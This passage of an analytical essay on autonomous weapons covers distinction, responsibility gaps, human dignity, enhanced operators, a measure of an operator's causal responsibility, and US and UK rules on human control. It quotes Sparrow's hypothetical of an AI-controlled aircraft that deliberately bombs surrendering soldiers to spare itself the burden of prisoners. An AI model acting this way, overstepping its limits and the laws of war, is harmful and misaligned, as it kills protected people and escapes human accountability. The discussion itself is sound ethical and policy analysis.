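That judgement can be right about civilians and still fail to protect soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A commander may know that every villager has left, but not that a man in the trench will surrender in ten minutes. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* reports that some autonomous weapons can already recognise raised hands. Wounds are harder to judge, because a wounded soldier loses his protection if he keeps fighting. The weapon therefore has to determine whether he can still fight.

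The same article notes that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman who can hear a man screaming must therefore take more care than a pilot who strafes the trench from a fast jet. Taken alone, this rule would reward an army for buying weapons with poor sensors, since a drone that cannot detect wounds could not be expected to spare the wounded. The duty of precaution therefore has to cover the choice of weapon as well. The technocratic proposal would need sensors good enough to detect surrender and incapacity, while the human-centred one would need an operator who looks for them and a working link, which jamming often breaks at the front.

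In a town, fighters may be a small minority, many civilians may carry guns, and a person's status can depend on what happened before the camera arrived. Even with a small error rate, most of the people identified as fighters would be civilians. An autonomous weapon that fired only at people it saw shooting at someone would avoid most of these errors, but it would rarely attack and might still kill the man with the wolf. A commander who wanted it to find lookouts and people planting bombs would have to accept weaker evidence. The human-centred proposal has the better case here, provided the operator has time, outside information and permission to refuse an attack. If she approves nearly every attack, the town is no safer than with the software alone.

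### Enhancements for judging status

An enhancement helps determine a person's status if it gives the operator evidence that the software lacks or makes her more likely to use such evidence. A display could show what the man beside the pickup truck did over the last ten minutes. It could also warn her that two-thirds of the vehicles in the district look like the one she is hunting, a fact the commander in RAND's scenario needed. Training could cover local customs, such as who carries guns and why. The operator's review is valuable because it is independent of the software, and hiding the software's label until she has recorded her own view would protect that independence.

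Drugs, brain stimulation and ethics training do less to help an operator tell combatants from civilians. A pilot who stays alert may notice that a man has dropped his rifle, but alertness will not help her determine whether he was ever a fighter.

Brain–computer interfaces that transmit the operator's orders affect only speed. Koecke's Mode B would make judgements about status worse, because it can fire as soon as the soldier's brain reacts to a gun, before anyone has considered why the man is holding it. Faster equipment can improve these judgements indirectly if the operator uses the time she saves to look at the target for longer. In most reviews, however, an interface would save her less than a second, which is too little time to notice a wolf that would explain the gun.

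## Who is responsible when the operator is replaced, or enhanced?

When a weapon without an operator kills the wrong person, someone who designed, bought or deployed it is usually still to blame. Responsibility is harder to assign when none of them could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the death. Enhancement creates a different problem, because others will expect more of an operator who can do more, and they may blame her for mistakes that a drug, a device or the software helped to cause.

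### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI understands the situation and bombs them deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime.

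Sparrow first considers blaming the programmers. That would be fair if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets. A machine that learns from experience can also act in ways its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming them for those actions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

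Armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they would an officer whose artillery shells land off target. But a shell does not choose its target, and Sparrow argues that the more a weapon really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice.

The last candidate for responsibility is the machine, but punishment only makes sense if the offender can suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and sending it to die would be as serious as sending a soldier. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders don't control but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

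Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He accepts that accidents happen, but he objects to weapons that would typically leave nobody responsible, because an army that used them would wrong either the victims or an officer blamed for a choice he did not make.

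He thinks requiring human approval would remove the problem only temporarily, because faster fighting and radio jamming would push armies to drop the requirement. Even a pilot with the final say may depend on software to identify hostile aircraft, and someone still has to answer for it if the identification is wrong.

Sparrow's argument applies to machines with something like beliefs and values of their own. He treated the weapons of 2007 as comparable to artillery. A drone that mistakes a hoe for a rifle is closer to a shell that lands off target than to the vengeful aircraft in his example, though the drone's errors are harder to predict than the shell's.

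### Replies to Sparrow

One reply is that commanders are responsible for taking the risk. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, points out that commanders know an autonomous weapon may behave unexpectedly, and that they impose this danger on everyone in the area by using it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) adds that the commander decides whether to activate the weapon and can foresee that it may make mistakes. This is convincing when the risk was unreasonable. But drivers also know that cars sometimes kill people, and we don't blame a careful driver for every death.

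Leveringhaus also questions whether killing in war is permissible only if someone can answer for it. On a rival view, it depends on whether the person killed was liable to attack. That view might justify a machine's attack on an enemy soldier, but it could not justify a farmer's death to the family, because the farmer was not liable to attack.

*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests that someone could accept responsibility in advance, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. This resembles the typed signature in Arkin's design. It partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the officer has agreed to the arrangement. But an officer who agrees to take the blame may not deserve it, and the victim's relatives might see the officer only as a well-rewarded scapegoat.

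Other replies spread responsibility among several people. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) explains how shared responsibility could work with the example of a strike by a remotely piloted drone. A soldier reports a man digging, apparently to plant a bomb. Analysts confirm the report from close-up video, the commander gives the order and the operator fires.

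They all contribute knowingly to a shared end, so each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the death. This includes the analysts, even though they did not fire, and the operator, even though he was obeying orders. Miller adds that armed forces can close gaps in responsibility by redesigning these roles in advance, for instance by making analysts and commanders jointly accountable for identifying targets. If the failure is serious enough, he would consider criminal liability for a whole unit, with heavier punishment for its commanders.

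Miller would still prohibit weapons with nobody in the loop. He would allow some weapons with a person on the loop, normally only if people have enough time and information to override each attack. One possible exception is a mass air attack far from civilians, where a commander could decide once to let the machine respond.

### One mistaken strike

Suppose the drone that lost its radio link near the town continues by itself, labels a farmer's hoe as a rifle and kills him. Who is to blame depends on what people knew beforehand.

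If the engineers knew that the software makes this mistake at dusk and hid it, most of the blame falls on them. Miller would also hold them partly responsible, because he assigns a share of responsibility to designers who knew of a danger. If they reported the fault and the commander sent the drone at dusk anyway, he was reckless. Neither case leaves a responsibility gap, although establishing the facts may take an honest investigation.

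Suppose the engineers tested the drone thoroughly, the commander confined it sensibly, and the error had never appeared before. Miller could still say they share responsibility for the outcome, since he separates being responsible from being blameworthy. But nobody would deserve punishment. A new rule requiring someone to test the software on farm tools at dusk may protect other farmers, but nobody had that duty when the farmer was killed.

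A guided bomb can also fail without anyone having been negligent, and people call that an accident. So Sparrow's objection depends on how often autonomous weapons would cause deaths that were no one's fault. If such deaths were rare, the weapons would be no worse than bombs in this respect, but if they became routine, armies could no longer call each one unforeseeable, and it would be reckless to keep using the weapons.

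The doctrine of command responsibility seems to fit this situation, but it requires a subordinate to commit a crime, and software can't form criminal intent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the articles of the First Additional Protocol on commanders' duties and on failures to act. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures.

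According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), the leading authority goes against the argument that a commander who knows what a weapon can do should have known what it would do. A fast system may also cause harm before the commander has any warning. Prosecutors could instead charge the commander for his own decision, but the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, which a merely careless commander may lack.

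The state is easier to hold responsible, because it answers for what its armed forces do, whether a soldier or a machine carried out the attack. Leveringhaus notes that the United States compensated the victims of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base without authorisation and massacred Afghan civilians. However, a state may owe nothing if its forces took every feasible precaution and so broke no rule. Crootof has proposed "war torts" to make states pay for harm that criminal law does not cover, and a later version would make them pay even when a lawful attack harms civilians. The farmer's family could then be compensated without punishing an innocent officer, though they would still lack the person Sparrow thinks should answer to them.

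Families also need an explanation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes having no one to blame from other gaps, including public institutions giving citizens no explanation. The Pentagon left such a gap when it delayed publishing its findings on Minab, even though people had chosen the target, so keeping a person in the loop is not enough to close it.

### Is it worse to be killed by a machine?

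Some critics would object to the drone even if it never made a mistake and someone was always accountable for it, because they believe that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity. The philosopher Leonard Kahn, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, illustrates the intuition with a university that sends a robot to kill disease-carrying vermin in a derelict building. Few people would mind the robot choosing which animals to kill, but using the same method on people seems to express contempt for them.

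Leonard Kahn still rejects a total ban. He imagines an officer in a just war who has to capture a position and expects the only available soldiers to attack civilians. The officer also has machines that distinguish civilians from combatants very accurately. Kahn thinks the officer may use the machines, and must use them if capturing the position would also prevent mass atrocities. In another case, he thinks the officer should choose a machine over even disciplined soldiers because it is more accurate still.

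Leonard Kahn bases his argument on two levels of dignity. He holds that failing to spare civilians violates their basic dignity, because it destroys or badly damages their ability to direct their own lives. Showing contempt for combatants is a lesser violation, so sparing civilians takes priority. Kahn admits that he asserts this ranking somewhat dogmatically, and his examples assume an accuracy that nobody has demonstrated in a town. Still, a critic who wants to ban even highly accurate weapons has to explain why civilians should die to spare soldiers an indignity.

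Leveringhaus argues that a person who programs a machine to attack enemy soldiers has decided to kill, and the machine selects only which soldier to attack and when. A gunner who fires a mortar at an enemy position leaves to chance which soldiers die, and may never learn who they were. If firing the mortar does not violate the soldiers' dignity, it is hard to see why using the machine would.

The comparison works only if everyone the drone might attack is a combatant. On the road outside the pilot's town, the software would also decide who is a combatant, a decision gunners don't leave to a shell. Leveringhaus accepts that machines can't yet make this judgement and thinks it would be wrong to use them to hunt people.

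Leveringhaus sees more force in another objection, that a weapon with nobody in the loop attacks whoever it selects, with no chance of mercy. Soldiers have often held their fire out of pity when they were allowed to shoot. He regards losing that possibility as a real loss, but one that a large saving of lives could outweigh. An operator who automatically approves every target offers no more chance of mercy than the machine does.

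### Does an enhanced operator have a greater duty?

*Icarus' Wings* (2025), a volume from Austria's defence academy, includes a thought experiment about a soldier whose enhancements help him tell armed people from unarmed ones and so apply the rule of distinction more precisely. He would have greater duties, because the law requires all feasible precautions and more would be feasible for him. For example, a pilot who could clearly see a detail in a blurred video would have no excuse for overlooking it, though an ordinary pilot might.

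An enhanced pilot's extra duty should cover only what the enhancement improves. If a pill keeps her awake, she can't blame tiredness for failing to look, but she still may not know which farmers carry guns. Her commander also takes on a duty not to cancel the benefit by giving her more drones. If she declines the pill, she should say when she is too tired to continue, and a commander who keeps her on duty anyway is responsible for that decision.

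Enhancement can also weaken the grounds for blaming someone. Latheef, in *Ethics of Human Enhancement Technologies (HET) in Military Operations*, a 2026 thesis, examines four conditions for holding a soldier morally responsible: autonomy, capacity, agency and control. It concludes that enhancement could affect them in certain contexts and so challenge established ways of assigning responsibility. In the pilot's case, each condition could fail for a different reason:

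| Condition, roughly | What could undermine it | Who might share or take the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: she acts by her own choice | Her commander orders her to take a drug | The commander |
| Capacity: she can understand and weigh reasons | The drug makes her overconfident or dulls her emotions | Doctors and officers who knew of the effect and did not warn her |
| Agency: the decision is her own | A two-way link presents the software's conclusion as if it were her own thought | Those who designed and approved the link |
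| Control: she can start or stop the attack | A reactive interface fires before she has decided | Those who approved the interface |

A drug the operator was ordered to take therefore does not excuse everything she does afterwards. If a stimulant made her slightly too sure of herself, she could still study the video, and if a doctor had warned her about overconfidence, she should have checked twice. The Rome Statute excuses an intoxicated person only if the intoxication destroyed their capacity to understand or control what they did, and not if they chose to become intoxicated despite knowing the risk. An order might show that she did not choose the drug, but mild overconfidence falls far short of destroying that capacity. It might still justify a lighter punishment.

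Drugs that blunt emotion, which worry Wolfendale, would further weaken the case for blaming the operator. The case is weakest with the two-way link that Enemark fears, because the operator could not tell that there was anything to question.

*When “I” becomes “We”* cites the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini's argument that people who use a brain–computer interface accept some responsibility for what the machine does, for example if a brain-controlled wheelchair damages someone's property. This is reasonable for a user who chose the wheelchair, but less so for a soldier. Latheef and Henschke suggest in *Can a soldier say no to an enhancing intervention?* that military life can undermine the ability to refuse.

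Linking several people's brains would make blame even harder to assign, and researchers have already connected the brains of people in India and France over the internet. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* suggests that collective responsibility may suit decisions made this way better than individual responsibility. But Miller's version of collective responsibility requires each person to contribute knowingly, and *What will this do to me and my brain?* warns that users may not be fully aware of their exact role.

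### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the person who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. Its angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

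News reports focused on the pilots' loss of control and gave less attention to the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. The pilots did make a fatal error, but Elish argues that blaming them hides the role of the people who shaped the situation, including those who designed a system that gave pilots little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

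She sees the same pattern in the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the woman, and the car's automatic braking was switched off. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

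Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the public heard of it. Elish expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. She studies public perceptions, especially in America, rather than legal liability. Her few cases can't show how common the pattern is.

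The bombing at Tarnak Farm fits it only partly. Schmidt ignored warnings and deserved blame, but nobody had told him about the firing range.

The human-centred proposal could easily create moral crumple zones. If a drone pilot has 24 seconds to review each target, her approval does little to protect civilians but gives the military someone to blame. Enhancing her makes blaming her more tempting, because officials can point to her training, display and pills and ask how she failed to recognise a farmer. Blame should depend on what she could actually see and stop, which may be much less than the equipment was supposed to allow.

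The operator may also blame herself. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, compares the operator of an autonomous weapon to a Marine commander, who can't control each Marine in combat but still feels morally responsible for what they do. He warns that operators could suffer moral injury, lasting harm to a person's conscience, if their weapons violate the laws of war. He bases this on philosophy and research on soldiers' attachment to robots, so the prediction still needs testing on people who operate such weapons.

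### Measuring the operator's contribution

It would help to know how much an operator influences what a weapon does. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure of this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. It measures causal responsibility, meaning a person's influence on outcomes, not whether that person is morally to blame.

The measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, and one with two equally likely possibilities has an entropy of 1. In general, if the possible outcomes have probabilities p, then:

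H = −Σ p log₂ p

Let Y be the software's label for an object, "target" or "not a target", and let Z be what happens, "fire" or "don't fire". H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the weapon will fire. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. The operator's share of responsibility is:

H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

The share is 0 if the label always predicts the outcome, since she then adds nothing, and 1 if the label doesn't help predict the outcome at all, since it then depends entirely on her.

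For a small example with invented numbers, suppose the software examines 100 vehicles and labels 20 as targets. The pilot approves attacks on ten of these and never attacks any of the other 80. The weapon therefore fires at 10% of all vehicles:

H(Z) = −(0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9) = 0.469 bits

Among the 20 labelled vehicles, attack and no attack are equally likely, which gives 1 bit. Among the other 80 there is no uncertainty. The average is:

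H(Z | Y) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 bits

Her share is 0.2 ÷ 0.469, or about 43%. Other ways of doing the job give very different results:

| What the pilot does | Her share |
|---|---|
| Approves all 20 labelled targets and nothing else | 0% |
| Rejects two of the 20 because the video shows children | 14% |
| Rejects two of the 20 at random | 14% |
| Ignores the labels and tosses a coin for all 100 vehicles | 100% |

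Douer and Meyer use the measure to predict what an ideally rational operator would do. They rate the operator and the software by sensitivity, which is how far apart each one's readings of targets and other objects are, in standard deviations. If targets and other objects are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, a sensitivity of 1 means being right about 69% of the time, 2 about 84% and 3 about 93%. The operator combines her own information with the software's label, and trusts the label more when the software is better.

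If the software is more than twice as sensitive as she is, her share falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as sensitive, her share is close to zero. She still makes the final decision, but she rarely has a good reason to disagree with the software.

Enhancing the operator can raise her share of responsibility. In Douer and Meyer's main example, a fifth of the objects are targets. If we apply their formulas to this example, an operator with a sensitivity of 1 has a share of about 20% when she works with software of sensitivity 2. If training or a better display doubles her sensitivity to 2, her share rises to about 55%. But if engineers then improve the software to 3, her share drops back to about 23%. An enhanced operator keeps her influence only while her abilities keep pace with the software, or while she has evidence the software lacks.

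She can also have more influence if her priorities differ from those of the software's designers. If the software is three times as sensitive as she is, her share is less than 10% when their priorities match. It can reach 40% to 50% when she weighs mistakes very differently, perhaps because she cares much more about sparing civilians.

In an experiment reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), people behaved much as the model predicts when they and the system had the same incentives. They contributed less as the system improved, and they judged their own contribution fairly accurately. Their opinion of the system's abilities had the largest effect on how responsible they felt. Telling a pilot that she is responsible may therefore do little to make her feel responsible if she believes the software works almost as well without her.

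Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a person in the loop can be misleading. They acknowledge that their model ignores time, and in their application a person in the loop can have the same share of responsibility as a person on the loop. The model also assumes that the operator knows how good the software is and uses all her information perfectly, which tired and overloaded people do not.

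The measure has other limits that matter more for blame. It averages over many decisions, so it can't show who caused a particular death. In this application, it also gives no share to the commander who chose the area or the engineers who built the software. Nor does it account for whether the operator was right, so the pilot who notices children scores the same as the one who rejects targets at random. A pilot who approves every label, including one on a man with his hands raised, has a share of zero, although she could have saved him.

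## Could limits on the weapon work better, and what do states require?

A commander who doubts both the software and the operator can make their task easier by limiting what the weapon may do. If the drones near the town may attack only tanks, in a small area and for a short time, neither the software nor the pilot has to judge whether the man beside the pickup truck is a fighter. Such limits work well against objects such as tanks and missiles, and American and British policy already allows for them. They work less well where the battlefield can change after launch, or where an army needs to attack people among civilians. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 states meeting in Geneva could not agree to negotiate one.

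### Four limits

In 2021 the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. It proposed limits on all other autonomous weapons, including limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use.

A limit on target type removes decisions that software makes badly. The drawback is that drones restricted to tanks will let a fighter in a pickup drive past. The limit also depends on correct target recognition, which failed in the Patriot incidents of 2003.

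Limits on area and duration reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a heavy farm vehicle crosses each square kilometre once every two hours, and that the software mistakes 5% of these vehicles for tanks. If the drones search 36 square kilometres for six hours and see everything, the expected number of attacks on farmers is:

36 × 6 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 5.4

If the officer confines them to four square kilometres for 40 minutes, it is:

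4 × ⅔ × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.07

The risk falls by a factor of 81 without any improvement to the software, but the drones will also find fewer tanks. If the tanks were spread as evenly as the farm vehicles, the share of attacks that hit farmers would stay the same. To lower that share, the officer needs to know, for example, that the tanks are hidden in one wood or that farmers stay at home after dark.

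A limit on the number of attacks helps if the 5% estimate is badly wrong. With a limit of two attacks per mission, the drones cannot destroy more than two vehicles, however poor their recognition. The limit works even if the harm goes unnoticed, whereas Arkin's ethical adaptor disarms a drone only after someone or something detects unexpected harm.

These limits can also give the pilot more time. Suppose three of her five drones attack only tanks in the marked area and do not need her approval. The other two together nominate one target a minute. Even if one nomination in ten takes her three minutes, her work averages about 45 seconds per minute, so she can keep up. She could then study the man beside the pickup properly, which she could not do when all five drones needed her approval.

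### Rules that vary with the mission

Amoroso and Tamburrini, who propose graded rules for human control, think a single standard for all weapons would be either too strict or too loose. Requiring a person to order every attack would ban missile defences that few people object to. If careful planning before launch were always enough, as the Dutch government has argued, a weapon could search for targets for hours with no further restraint.

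Their rules take the form "if the weapon does this, in this place and in this way, a person must do at least that". The first part covers the weapon's targets and purpose, its surroundings, and features that make it less predictable, such as learning or operating in a swarm. The second part sets one of five levels of control, adapted from a scale by Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
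2. A program suggests several targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. A state could use a lower level of human control only if other states had agreed to an exception for that kind of weapon and use. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest several exceptions:

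| Mission | Least human control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defending a base against incoming missiles | Level 4 | The targets are objects |
| Attacking a target that people chose during planning | Level 3 | A person only has to confirm that nothing has changed |
| Attacking soldiers at sea or in a desert with no civilians | Level 3 | A person can check whether anyone is surrendering or wounded |
| Searching for fighters near a town | Level 1 or 2 | No exception applies |

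They reject level 5 unless the time and area are so restricted that people have in effect chosen the targets. They would accept a salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They are doubtful about a missile that searches for any suitable target inside a box on a map.

When the software draws a red box around the man and prompts the pilot to approve a strike, she is working at level 3, which the rules don't allow near a town. Her display would have to show her several possible targets or leave her to find them herself. That might help her think, but if she always picks the software's first suggestion, she is only nominally at level 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also require displays that explain the software's suggestions, and training in how the weapon tends to fail.

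Their strict default differs from the ICRC's approach, which bans two categories and regulates the rest. Under the default, a new kind of weapon needs a high level of human control until states agree otherwise, so a government cannot exploit a gap in the list of bans. The disadvantage is that states must first accept the default.

### Can a weapon with nobody in the loop extend its user's will?

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks level 5 can count as meaningful human control much more often. He argues that people control a weapon through the limits they set before launch, and that a weapon confined this way extends its user's will.

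Some of these limits are physical. A drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a large building. The user then chooses a time and place that suit the weapon. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell tanks from cars but may mistake bulldozers or large farm machines for tanks. A user who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it near farms only at night.

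Finally, the user sets the conditions for an attack. He can require several sensors to agree, raise the confidence threshold or upload a list of markings that identify what the weapon must never attack. If the tanks are on soft ground that carries little vibration, he may switch off the vibration sensor, because otherwise the weapon would never fire. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. On this view, people need to be in the policy loop but not always in the firing loop.

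Wood contrasts such weapons with "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to hand over their own judgement. Software that recommends targets can have this effect even though it cannot fire. If Wood is right, the officer who sent out tank-hunting drones under tight limits has more control than the pilot who approves every red box, even though only the pilot is in the loop. The officer decided what the drones would attack, while the pilot left that judgement to the software.

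This is a strong argument against treating a human click as proof of control. It is less reassuring about civilians, because Wood's standard for control is easy to meet. He says someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the weapon and is using it criminally. He also counts an attack as under control if the user knows the weapon might hit a bulldozer and it does. Protection for the bulldozer's driver then depends on the rules on distinction and precaution.

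Wood also rejects Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, that a system must respond to moral reasons to be under human control. In his example, a thermostat keeps his office at the temperature he chose, but cannot account for a visit from a colleague with a medical condition. Wood still controls the thermostat, and if he forgets the visit and the colleague falls ill, the mistake is his. The comparison fits a weapon whose targets stay lawful throughout its search, but fits less well when the targets are people, because a person can surrender after the weapon is launched.

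Wood assumes that states act in good faith, excludes weapons that keep learning after launch, and says he is not arguing for the use of autonomous weapons. He shows that the absence of an operator does not by itself rule out control. Whether a particular set of limits is good enough still has to be judged for each mission.

### Command instead of control

Militaries would need a way to set these limits and record who is responsible for them. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that a commander could sign an "advance control directive" before sending out a weapon that nobody will be able to supervise. The idea is modeled on the advance care directive, which patients sign to tell doctors what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

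The idea addresses two problems with supervision. People cannot follow a missile defence that acts within seconds, and they stop paying attention to an underwater vehicle that does nothing for weeks. Devitt would have commanders rehearse with both in simulation, slowing down the missile defence and speeding up the underwater vehicle, with lawyers, engineers and other specialists present. They would then write down what the system may do. Devitt's list of what to record includes the machine's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the authorised missions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the records the machine must keep, and who is responsible for each function.

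For the drones near the town, the officer's directive might state that the software confuses farm vehicles with tanks, that the drones may not fire after losing their link, and that he would rather lose a drone than fire when in doubt. The manufacturer would be accountable for the recognition figures and the officer for the choice of area. Devitt adds that a commander who received only part of the relevant information could not be morally responsible for the decision. That would help protect the officer from blame if his engineers had hidden a fault from him.

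Devitt acknowledges a weakness in her model. Research on medical directives has often found no link to the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and conversations rarely cover what actually happens. She replies that a machine can be restricted to a few functions and will not change its mind. This is only a partial answer, because medical directives fail largely when circumstances differ from what the patient expected, and battles also unfold in unexpected ways. She gives the example of the Battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan nearly led the British to disaster.

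Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase for a different idea. They start from mission command, a practice in many Western armies in which a commander states the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. An autonomous system would likewise act on its own within the commander's intent. They argue that direct control loses the speed that makes AI useful, and that it fails when an enemy jams the communications link.

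Devitt's directive lists what the machine may do, whereas mission command leaves room for initiative. If the officer's intent is to clear the road of enemy fighters, the drones have to decide who is a fighter, which is the judgement that limits were supposed to remove. Hepworth and colleagues themselves say that mutual trust, a basic principle of mission command, does not apply to machines and that shared understanding applies only partly. Controls would still limit the machine's behaviour, but the farmer's safety would depend on those controls and not on the statement of intent.

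### When the battlefield changes, or the enemy is faster

A commander sets limits using what he knows at launch, and this knowledge goes out of date. Suppose the officer chooses a night when farmers stay at home, so that the chance of a civilian vehicle entering the area in any ten minutes is only 2%. The chance that at least one has entered after 40 minutes is:

1 − 0.98⁴ = 8%

Amoroso and Tamburrini report that a newer version of the Harpy can search for radars for up to nine hours. Over that time the same small risk grows to:

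1 − 0.98⁵⁴ = 66%

The enemy can also move. A radar that stood in an empty field at launch may be next to a school when the weapon finds it. Shorter missions reduce this danger, and so does a link that lets someone cancel the attack. The officer can program the drones to return or hold fire if the enemy jams the link, but jamming will then protect the enemy's tanks.

An enemy can also use the limits to escape. If fighters learn that the drones ignore pickups, they will travel in pickups. The army must then send soldiers, have a pilot judge each vehicle, or relax the limit. A commander under pressure will be tempted to relax it, but a written directive at least shows who relaxed it.

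The objection that slower armies lose applies to some limits more than others. A drone allowed to attack only tanks in a small area reacts as fast as one allowed to attack anything. But planning takes longer, because a commander must find out how the weapon fails and what is in the area. An army under sudden attack may not have that time. It could prepare directives in peacetime, but they could become outdated, as the file on the school in Minab did.

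Speed is a bigger problem for Amoroso and Tamburrini, since their default requires a person to choose each target. Their exceptions reduce the problem by letting machines react fastest against incoming missiles, where delay is most dangerous. They also see a benefit in slowing down other attacks. If two states' weapons react to each other faster than anyone can follow, they could start or widen a war that neither government wanted. Still, an army that keeps to the default could lose battles to one that does not, and its soldiers and civilians would suffer as a result.

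These writers all argue from examples, and none tests limits in the field. A military could test them cheaply by flying unarmed drones under different limits and counting how many tanks and how many civilian vehicles they would have attacked.

### What the United States and Britain require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not define its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the 2023 version sets more specific requirements. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. As Wood notes, trained operators must also be able to understand the weapon easily, see its status, and switch its functions on and off by clear procedures.

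The directive is also graded, much like Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules. It exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks and target only objects. But these are rules for approving weapons, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The 2023 text may not last long, because the 90 days President Trump gave the Pentagon to update it ended on 3 September.

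The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard more precise in its draft of the defence bill for 2027, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to allow people to supervise them and to intervene or stop them, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would keep a central record of failures and near misses, and no autonomous system could decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

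These provisions would improve on an undefined phrase, and the records would make it easier to investigate a mistaken strike. It is less clear what supervision would mean for a drone whose link has failed. Testing could also be a weak point, because the bill would make the Pentagon's testing office check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, while the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. Its draft can become law only if Congress passes it and the president signs it.

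The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of these weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. A command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

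The approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more on defence than the drones cost. The mission as Vincent quotes it does not mention human judgement. The directive would still apply to the command's weapons, but the command's officers will have targets for speed and cost and only a general standard for judgement.

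British policy leaves more room for limits set in advance. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. That involvement can be real-time supervision or setting the weapon's operating limits beforehand. Allowing the second option puts Britain closer to Wood than to Amoroso and Tamburrini.

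British forces have sometimes been stricter in practice. With an early version of the Brimstone missile, the operator could only mark an area, in which the missile searched for targets by itself. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow this, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent request for a version that a person could guide to a chosen target with a laser. The early version was suited to a war against columns of tanks, but British forces in Afghanistan were fighting among civilians.

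### The Geneva talks

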